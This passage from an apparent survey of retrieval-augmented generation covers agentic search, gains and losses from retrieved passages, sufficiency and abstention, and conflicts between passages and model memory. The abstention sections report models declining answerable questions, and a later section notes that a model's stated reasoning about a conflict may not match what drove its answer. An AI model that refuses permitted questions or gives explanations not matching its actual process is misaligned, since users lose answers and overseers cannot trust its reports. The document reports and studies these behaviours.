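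Terminology lists can improve retrieval with less effort. In *ReSearch* (2026), a search system for Earth science data, writing out abbreviations such as MODIS in the index raised recall at 10 from 0.05 to 0.12 for BM25 and from 0.02 to 0.06 for embeddings. The test had only 14 queries, and recall remained low. When an abbreviation has several meanings, the list must include each of them. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) describes a dictionary, built partly from public glossaries and railway documents, that stores all the validated meanings of each acronym.

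A language model can also rewrite the question in the collection's vocabulary before the search, but if it misreads the question, it searches for the wrong thing. In *Think Before You Link*, a model read the Japanese newspaper abbreviation for the United States as a surname, so it searched for the surname instead of the country.

Metadata filters restrict the search to, say, one machine or document type, which removes similar passages about other equipment. In Kovalskii and colleagues' system, a language model chooses a subject area and then a collection within it before the search begins. A wrong choice can exclude the right passage, so the researchers write detailed descriptions of each area and provide a default for failed choices.

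### Repeated search by the model

Agentic RAG can recover from a poor first query because early results often contain the collection's terms, which the model can use in its next search. The model can also find one fact and then search for another that depends on it. A Microsoft system by Suresh and colleagues lets the model search the collection, look for keywords within one document, or open a document at a chosen line. On BRIGHT, the model made between four and five of these tool calls per question and used 2.6 times as many tokens as with a single search.

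*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that repeated search cost up to 3.6 times as much as a fixed sequence of steps. The model rewrote queries better, but the fixed system's reranker selected documents better, so combining the two may work best.

More searching does not necessarily produce better answers. Among five agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the least accurate searched the most, using about 32 rounds per question. The most accurate used about 11, though it often tried several queries in one round. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the best systems changed their queries more between searches.

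An early error can misdirect later searches. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a case in which the first results concerned a neighbouring topic. Twelve rounds of five results each then produced only 28 different documents, and the search never reached the two most important parts of the question. In *QREF* (2026), agents answered 11 of 41 questions correctly when no round of queries was ineffective, but only 16 of 259 when at least one was. Harder questions probably cause both bad queries and wrong answers, so this difference overstates the damage from bad queries. In *Harness-Search* (2026), continuing to search found at least one new relevant document in only 347 of the 1,667 cases where some were missing.

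An agent may fail to answer a question even when its search finds the right page. Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt, instead of an uninformative one, raised accuracy by 51 points for one agent and 22 points for the other. Even with the decisive passage in its prompt, the second agent used up its search budget without giving an answer in 19 of 51 runs.

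## When a retrieved passage improves an answer and when it spoils one

Adding retrieved passages to a prompt corrects some of a model's answers and spoils others. Overall accuracy rises if more answers are corrected than spoiled, which depends on how many of the questions the model could already answer without the passages.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a developer asks a model every test question closed-book and sorts the questions into known, where the answer was right, and unknown, where it was wrong. The developer then asks them all again with retrieved passages. The change in accuracy is

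net change = u · g − k · l

where u is the share of unknown questions and k the share of known ones, so that u + k = 1. The gain g is the percentage of unknown questions that the model now gets right. The loss l is the percentage of known questions that it now gets wrong.

Pandey (2026) measured these quantities for small models in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* Five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, where many questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each model was tested under up to four conditions: no passages, keyword search, embedding search and oracle retrieval. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the main results cover the 756 questions whose answers appeared in it. The 8-billion-parameter model answered only 200 questions and was not tested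 with oracle retrieval.

The 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the answers. With embedding search it gained 8.0% of the unknown questions but lost 51.2% of the known ones:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 percentage points

Even with oracle retrieval, where the passage contains the answer, the loss was 41.6% of what the model had known. The gain was 14.6%, for a net change of +4.2 points.

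The gains and losses cancel when u · g = k · l. Since u = 1 − k, this happens at a known share of

k* = g / (g + l)

Below this break-even share, retrieval raises accuracy, and above it, retrieval lowers accuracy. The table applies the formula to Pandey's results for three models.

| Model size | Known share | Break-even, embedding search | Net change, embedding search | Break-even, oracle | Net change, oracle |
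|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 6.7% | −1.6 | 14.9% | +4.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 10.4% | −1.9 | 21.9% | +4.9 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 13.5% | −3.0 | 26.0% | +4.2 |

The formula implies that retrieval helps more in fields where a model answers few questions correctly without it, because there are few correct answers to lose. If the 7-billion-parameter model had answered only 2% of the questions correctly without retrieval, the same rates of gain and loss would have produced a net change of +6.8 points. Kandpal and colleagues' results on rare facts fit this pattern.

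But developers cannot apply the 13.5% threshold elsewhere. If retrieval let a model answer 60% of its unknown questions but made it miss 5% of its known ones, retrieval would break even when 92% of the questions were known. The gain also depends on the search. General-purpose retrievers often do worse on specialised vocabulary, so a rare subject can lower the gain (g) as well as the known share (k).

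Pandey's test conditions were unfavourable to retrieval. Embedding search put the answer in its top five passages for only 28% of the Natural Questions items and 21% of the HotpotQA items. The four smaller models were quantised (their weights were rounded to save memory). Scoring required an exact match, so "between 1887 and 1889" was marked wrong for the Eiffel Tower's construction because the key was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle gain from 14.6% to about 21%. If passages make answers wordier, exact matching also exaggerates the loss. An oracle passage only had to contain the answer's words, which may not be enough for a question that needs two articles.

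Some of the harm was probably still real. The 8-billion-parameter model was not quantised, yet its accuracy fell from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5% with retrieved passages, depending on the search method. When Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the standard instruction and 19.5% with no passages.

### Results for larger models

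Larger models seem to lose less from retrieval, although few studies report gains and losses separately. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 questions and claims with 5 to 100 retrieved passages. Their no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer with passages was at least as good as its answer without them. The rate was above 75% for every model.

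This measure can make a weak model look robust, because an answer that is wrong both with and without retrieval counts as undamaged. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the rate equals 1 − k · l. Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model lost half of its known answers with embedding search, yet its no-degradation rate would be about 90%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report robustness multiplied by accuracy. In their tests, robustness was much lower on customer-support questions that needed long answers. Many technical questions are more like these than like quiz questions.

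Retrieval helped a weaker model but made little difference to a stronger one in a test on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule until it fuses. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about the field, and three language models graded the answers out of 100. Google's Gemma 4 scored 34.7 without retrieved evidence and 48.5 or 49.4 with it, depending on which of two research agents supplied the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without evidence and 63.9 or 64.5 with the same two agents, and neither difference was statistically significant.

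GPT-5.4 may have already known most of the published physics that the agents found. Many of its remaining errors were in calculations, which a passage can't necessarily fix. Passages may still have changed its answers, with gains and losses nearly cancelling to produce the near-zero change. That change is also weak evidence of how retrieval would affect answers that depend on unpublished records of experiments, which a public model could not have learned.

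Retrieval can make individual answers worse even when it improves the average. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that retrieval raised a 10-billion-parameter model's average score on three question sets, but more than 30% of its HotpotQA answers got worse. They scored answers by similarity to a reference answer, so some of these declines may reflect small differences in wording.

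The Technion team then tried to predict which questions would benefit from retrieved passages, so that a system could use passages only for those. Statistics about the question and the collection, available before the search, did not help. The best predictor compared the question, the passages and the generated answers, which required generating extra answers. A predictor that used the model's internal state before it answered closed much of the gap. Using passages selectively gave better answers than using them every time.

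A developer can measure g and l on the questions the system will face. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. With retrieved passages, it gets 4 of those 20 wrong and 40 of the other 80 right. Then g is 50%, l is 20%, and accuracy rises by 36 percentage points. Because the estimate of l comes from only 20 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. This test shows that retrieval helps on these questions, but it can't establish how often retrieval spoils a correct answer.

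### Sufficient context

The net-change equation counts a refusal as a wrong answer. In technical work a refusal is often better than a guess, and sometimes it is the only correct response. *ERA* (2026), a method for training models to answer honestly, distinguishes four cases:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
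| Model does not know it | Answer from the passages | Decline |

When neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved passages contain the answer, *ERA* treats even a correct response as a lucky guess and trains the model not to give it. An organisation that requires a source for every statement might also want the model to decline when it knows the answer but the passages lack it.

To apply such rules, a system has to judge whether the passages are good enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. This judgement requires only the question and the passages, not the right answer.

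Sufficiency is a stricter requirement than relevance. If someone asks what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it points to the Paris in France. Context can be sufficient even if the reader must combine facts from several passages, but not if the reader must invent the link between them. Sufficient context can still be wrong, as an outdated manual might be, because the definition requires only that the answer be plausible.

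Joren and colleagues labelled 115 examples by hand for whether they had sufficient context, then compared several automatic raters with those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking only whether the passages contained the known answer matched 81%. The team then used Gemini to label three question sets. Only about 45% of the examples in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, had sufficient context, compared with 77% in FreshQA, which asks about changing facts and comes with hand-picked web pages.

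### How models of 2024 used it

Models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

Some of this fall is desirable, because the passages made more questions answerable. Gemini's 100% also matches its result on FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to decline. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with its accuracy in the same experiments, which allows a refusal rate of at most about 49% on any of the three sets.

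Errors by the automatic rater do not affect the results for the 115 hand-labelled examples. In this table, "wrong" covers incorrect answers given instead of refusals, which Joren and colleagues call hallucinations.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
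| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude was rarely wrong when the context was sufficient but often wrong when it was not. A developer who tested it only with sufficient context would have missed those errors. The test used only 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient examples, so small differences between the models are not reliable.

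With insufficient context, the leading models did far better on the larger question sets, answering correctly between 35% and 62% of the time. They had already learned some of the answers in training. Other questions were yes-or-no, so a guess could be right, or needed several facts, of which the passages supplied one and the model the rest. In some cases the rater had mislabelled the context. The lower figures in the table suggest that this success depends heavily on the questions, so developers in specialised fields shouldn't count on it.

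### Choosing when to answer

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, so a system that declined in every such case would lose those answers. To decide when to decline, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. To get this estimate from open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model to check each one several times. They asked commercial models for their two most likely answers and the probability of each.

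Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combined the two signals into a score that predicts wrong answers. The system answers only if the score passes a threshold, which developers can set higher for medical questions than for creative work. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the system answers only 70 of them and gets 50 right, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 71%, but it withholds 10 correct answers.

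At the same share of questions answered, combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence improved accuracy by 2–10% over confidence alone for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The improvement was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA, but the label didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue. Fine-tuning worked less well. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, with the answer replaced by "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. After training, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

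The method keeps correct answers that come partly from the model's memory, even though the retrieved text does not fully support them. This is useful for a quiz, but for a maintenance procedure that workers must be able to check, the simpler rule of declining to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient may be better.

### Newer tests of abstention

Newer open models still answer questions when the retrieved documents lack the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in these cases. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions. The most cautious models also refused more questions that the documents did answer. Phi-4, which had the 40.0% rate, declined 18.3% of those.

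Leading commercial models differ in how often they decline questions that the retrieved passages could answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of such questions, GPT-5 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. Claude also detected every contradiction between passages and correctly declined to answer, whereas many models relied on one of the passages. A low refusal rate may therefore reflect better reading or less caution.

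Chen and colleagues built a check that runs before the model answers. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together represents them as sufficient. They tested it on pairs of examples, one with sufficient context and one without, and it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

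OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% on this test using the prompt from Joren and colleagues. It could only reply yes or no, so it often gave both examples in a pair the same label, which earned half a point. The comparison therefore understates how well it can judge sufficiency. Neither result can be compared with Gemini's 93%, which measured something else.

When Chen and colleagues ran their check before the 12 models, it prevented some guesses, but the models still answered an average of 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%. The share of sufficient cases answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

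Chen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on confidence as a signal in specialised fields. They tested four methods that examine a generated answer, including the repeated self-checking that Joren and colleagues used for open models. On questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised, all four ranked the evidence barely better than chance. This matters for a small company, which would need the signal on subjects the model doesn't know. However, the model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

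Most of these tests give one label to the whole question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the retrieved passages only partly cover, where the model should answer one part and decline another. For example, a worker may ask for a pressure limit and its exceptions when the passage gives only the limit. The model would have to guess the exceptions to answer in full, but it would withhold useful information if it declined the whole question.

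### Irrelevant and misleading passages

Off-topic passages can make a model decline questions it could otherwise answer. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a quantised 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects. The model answered 83.7% correctly without passages and 77.6% with ordinary retrieved passages. With three true but off-topic passages, it declined every time. The prompt in both conditions with passages told the model to answer only from the context, and it followed that instruction even on questions it had answered correctly without passages.

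This is harmful in a general assistant, which becomes useless for those questions, but it is correct behaviour in a system that must cite a source. Loosening the instruction may not restore the lost answers, as with Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model.

Passages on the right subject that lack the right answer often do more harm than random text. In a review, Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cuconasu and colleagues in which adding random documents raised accuracy by up to 35% in some cases, while high-ranking documents without the answer did more damage. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that closely related text was more likely to distract models. But random text can also do harm. Thakur and colleagues found that models still invented answers when all the documents were irrelevant.

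A better retriever may still return such near misses. If the collection lacks the right page, the top results will be the closest wrong passages, such as the temperature limit for another pump in the same series. Metadata filters can remove some of these.

Telling a model to decline offers little protection against a passage that contains false information. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the correct one. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the instruction to decline worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency check is unlikely to catch this error, because the altered passage still supports a definite answer. Unless another passage contradicts it, the model can detect the error only from its parametric knowledge.

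### Prompt length

Extra text can lower accuracy even if it contains nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They separately asked the models to repeat the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find them.

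With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters repeated the text exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank spaces usually made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it.

The team then blocked the model from using the filler, so it could process only the facts and the question. The only difference from the short version was the distance between them. Llama's accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on the general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens. On a simple task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, it fell from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues link the effect to how models learn to handle position in training, where some distances are much more common than others.

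Larger commercial models were mostly less sensitive. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on general knowledge and 7.0 on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on general knowledge but gained 6.2 on school mathematics. The published results for Claude are less reliable because they repeat the same numbers for two different tasks.

These lengths are realistic for retrieval. The first Ontario Power Generation system put 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of passages into each prompt. The models that Du and colleagues tested are now old, and the newer ones that Cao and colleagues tested usually did at least as well with more passages. Still, Cao and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 would gain 8 points, and a 4-billion-parameter model 15, if extra passages never made an answer worse. Their calculation kept the best answer from several attempts, so part of that gain is luck. It also can't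 separate the effect of length from that of distracting content.

Including fewer passages may leave the answer out of the prompt. Hamilton and colleagues got more correct answers by including three whole manuals than by retrieving parts of them. A developer should therefore test several passage counts on real questions instead of assuming that fewer is better.

Du and colleagues shorten the prompt after the search by having the model copy out the relevant facts, then answer from that copy in a new prompt without the long text. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o improved by at most 4 points on questions that required finding facts among many documents. The method requires an extra call to the model, and it fails if the model copies the wrong facts or leaves out an exception.

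## What a model does when a passage contradicts what it learned

A retrieved passage can contradict what the model learned in training. Suppose a model learned that the maximum daily dose of a drug is 30 mg, and the passage says 300 mg. The model should keep its own answer if the passage contains a typing error, but follow the passage if it learned the limit wrongly or for a different condition. Often nothing in the prompt shows which has happened, and the wrong choice gives a limit that is wrong by a factor of ten.

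### Kinds of conflict and how researchers measure them

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses three categories of knowledge conflict from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. In a context-memory conflict, such as the dose example, a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved passages contradict each other, as when one leaflet gives 30 mg and another 300 mg. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it may answer 30 mg to one wording of the question and 300 mg to another.

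To study a context-memory conflict, researchers first have to find out what the model would answer without the passage. A single closed-book answer may be a guess, so in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had each of eight models write a passage supporting its answer, then asked the question again with that passage in the prompt. Between 2% and 17% of the answers to PopQA questions changed, depending on the model, and the researchers discarded those questions.

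The context-following rate is the share of conflicts in which the model gives the passage's answer. Many papers report a memorisation ratio instead:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies with the model's original answer, and p_s is the share with the answer substituted in the passage. The ratio excludes replies that match neither. If a model gives its original answer in 20 of 100 conflicts, the passage's answer in 50 and something else in 30, then M is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. The model followed the passage in 50% of conflicts, so 1 − M, which is 71%, overstates how often it did so.

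### Why the early results seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly with a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the country fought Germany. The models were versions of T5, an early text generator, fine-tuned by the team on question sets. A model trained on Natural Questions kept its original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger models kept their original answers more often, at least on questions like those in their training set.

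Two years later, Xie and colleagues found almost the opposite. They had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in support of a different answer, instead of swapping names. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the answer ChatGPT had learned, its memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7%. This means that when it gave one of the two answers, it followed the passages about 96% of the time. The other seven models did so 84% to 98% of the time.

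*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares this 96% with a figure of about 47% for how often the 2021 models ignored the document. The 47% is a poor summary of Longpre and colleagues' results, which varied greatly with the training data and the questions. Still, the two papers being compared left later researchers with opposite impressions of how models behave.

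Part of the explanation is how consistent the altered passage is with itself. Xie and colleagues also gave their models passages with swapped names, and the models often kept their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. One of these passages named London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. A leaflet would be inconsistent in the same way if it gave the limit as 300 mg but also gave a maximum of three 10 mg tablets.

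But incoherence can't be the whole explanation. Longpre and colleagues used swapped names throughout, yet in one experiment the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's training set and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) similarly reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained with several passages per question. A model usually follows even a clumsily altered passage if it has not memorised the answer, or if its training has taught it to rely on passages.

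### Altered drug doses and other facts

A test with only false passages would give a perfect score to a model that ignored every passage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore included cases where a correct passage contradicted a model's wrong answer. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from documents in six domains: drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and locations. They then altered the answer in each document, multiplying dosages, news figures and Olympic records by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to 100 years, and replacing names and locations with similar, invented or comical ones.

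The table shows what six models did when exactly one source was right. The remaining replies matched neither source.

| Model | Only memory right: kept memory | Only memory right: followed document | Only document right: followed document | Only document right: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
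| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

When the retrieved document was false, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gave up correct answers more than 60% of the time, and Claude Opus did so half as often. Opus accepted correct documents about as often as GPT-4o, so its resistance to false ones did not make it harder to correct.

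Whether such resistance improves accuracy depends on how reliable the collection is. Let w be the share of these conflicts in which the document is right. GPT-4o's accuracy is 0.903w + 0.327(1 − w), while a model that always followed the document would have accuracy w. The two are equal at w = 0.327 / (0.327 + 0.097), or about 77%. Above that share, GPT-4o would be more accurate if it always followed the document. For Claude Opus, the threshold is about 86%. This calculation assumes that real errors resemble the artificial ones, but it suggests that a model's judgement can improve little on a well-maintained collection.

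The size of an error in a document affects whether a model accepts it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and corrected this to 30 mg with it. Given a version with the dose altered to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the altered dose was 300 mg, it rejected the tenfold error but returned to its original wrong answer of 20 mg. Across the dataset, models followed documents less often as the altered value moved further from the original.

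Models also followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For three models, Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities each model gave the tokens of its closed-book answer. For each 10-point rise in confidence, the rate at which models followed the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points. This held in all six domains, including drug dosages.

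Most of these tests used one document per question. When the team added four related documents, GPT-4o followed the false one in 38% of cases instead of 58%. Claude Opus's rate of following correct documents also fell, from 90% to 78%.

Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more errors than a normal collection would contain, so their rates don't estimate how often users get wrong answers. The answer key also has flaws, such as listing 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require an average speed of over 700 km/h.

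### Recent models and well-known facts

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies disagree because they put models in three different situations. If a passage stands alone, the passage's quality matters most. If the model's own answer also appears in the conversation, how well the model knows the fact matters most. If the instructions name one source to use, they matter more than either the passage's quality or the model's knowledge.

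Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested this with 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by Wikipedia page views. Each contradicting passage was a single invented sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model answered first and was then told in the next message that a new source disagreed. In a further test with 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the context-following rates.

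| Model | Passage alone | After answering: obscure facts | After answering: well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

After committing to an answer, Claude followed the passage in 85.1% of all cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0%. Merely telling the models their earlier answer in the same message had much less effect, and GPT-5.5 still followed the passage 98.2% of the time.

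An ordinary RAG system resembles the first condition, because the model receives the passages with the question, before it has answered. If the models treated the dose example like these questions, most of them would nearly always answer 300 mg. However, the first column overstates how often passages overrode real knowledge. Without any passage, the models answered 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong.

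The second condition has a similar problem because it changed two things at once, in that the model had committed to an answer and the prompt also warned it about the disagreement. Some of the false answers were also absurd, such as an Assyrian king being the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Llama could reject that without remembering who his father was.

The framework is only partly convincing as a reconciliation of the earlier studies. It explains the gap between the 2021 and 2023 studies by passage quality, but the experiment could not test this because every passage was the same kind of bare assertion. Xie and colleagues' comparison of swapped names with fluent text is better evidence. The paper's discussion of safety also misquotes a result, giving 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts when that is its rate for obscure facts. The paper's results do make a good case against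 comparing context-following rates from experiments with different prompts.

### Instructions about which source to use

When told to use only the document, all five models in that experiment followed the false sentence every time. Telling them to use their own knowledge worked well for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini but much less well for the other two.

Longer, more realistic passages are harder to ignore. Sun and colleagues took questions with more than one defensible answer and kept only those that a model answered consistently across several wordings. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible passage that contradicted it. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

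When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. Such an instruction may therefore fail when the error is believable, as with the 45 mg dose.

Every model also did worse at answering only from the passage when the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. Conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy out a sentence. A system that needs the exact limit from a leaflet may therefore do better to ask the model to copy the relevant sentence than to answer in its own words.

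Conflict can also distort grading, because a model asked to grade whether an answer is faithful to a passage may instead grade whether it is true. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache and a model repeated the advice. Its answer agreed with the answer key, which stated only that home treatment was possible, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

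The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, compared instructions to use only the passages, to prefer them, or to prefer memory. They counted an answer as accurate if it was the one the instruction called for, even if it was false. When the passages contradicted the model's memory, the passages-only instruction lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models by up to 10 points but raised that of Qwen2.5 models by nearly 20.

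In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context compliance" for cases in which a model follows the passage despite what it learned. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of 500 questions about common misconceptions. The only passage supplied with each question stated the misconception, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model answered 15.0% correctly. They did not ask the questions without a passage, so the result doesn't show how many more it would have answered correctly without the misconceptions.

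They also altered the passages for 2,250 other questions, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 63.0%. Telling it to override a passage that contradicted established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%. A longer prompt made it state the passage's answer and its own, identify the disputed claim and then decide. That raised accuracy to 78.1%, but Gemini scored only 67.2% with the longer prompt when the passages were unaltered. If most passages are correct, a prompt like this lowers overall accuracy.

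The longer prompt also makes the model write an account of how it resolved the conflict, but that account may not reflect what determined the answer. When Chen and colleagues inserted a statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same insertion hardly changed the answers of three Claude models. Even Gemini's large drop is not clear evidence that the account determines the answer, because Gemini may have followed the inserted statement as an instruction.

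### When retrieved passages disagree

When two passages disagree, a model tends to follow the one that matches what it learned. Xie and colleagues gave each of their eight models one passage that supported the model's own answer and one that contradicted it. On PopQA, the memorisation ratio was between 43% and 65%, compared with between 2% and 16% when both passages contradicted the model's answer. If one leaflet lists 30 mg and another lists 300 mg, a model that learned 30 mg will therefore choose 30 mg more often than if it had seen only the 300 mg leaflet.

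The number of passages on each side also matters. When two passages contradicted the model's answer and one supported it, ChatGPT's ratio was 30%, but GPT-4's was 50%. When two supported the answer and one contradicted it, both ratios were above 85%. Copies of the same error in several documents could therefore outweigh a single correct source.

Some models were sensitive to the order of the passages. PaLM 2's ratio was 39% when the passage that supported its answer came first and 72% when it came second, while GPT-4's barely changed. ChatGPT chose the contradicting passage's answer 57% of the time when it saw the full passage, but only 19% of the time when that passage was cut to a bare statement of its answer. Cutting down the supporting passage made almost no difference.

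Splitting a document into chunks can weaken its influence on a model's answer. On questions that required several facts, Xie and colleagues divided the evidence that ChatGPT had relied on into pieces and left the opposing evidence whole. ChatGPT switched to the opposing evidence in 38% of cases. In a RAG system, the model may favour a false explanation that fits into one chunk over a correct one spread across three.

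### Conflicting evidence on health questions

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested conflicts using existing documents instead of altered ones. The dataset has 920 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair give opposite answers to one of 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Scientific evidence determines the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. Two of these, the Meditron models, are medically trained versions of the general models listed above them.

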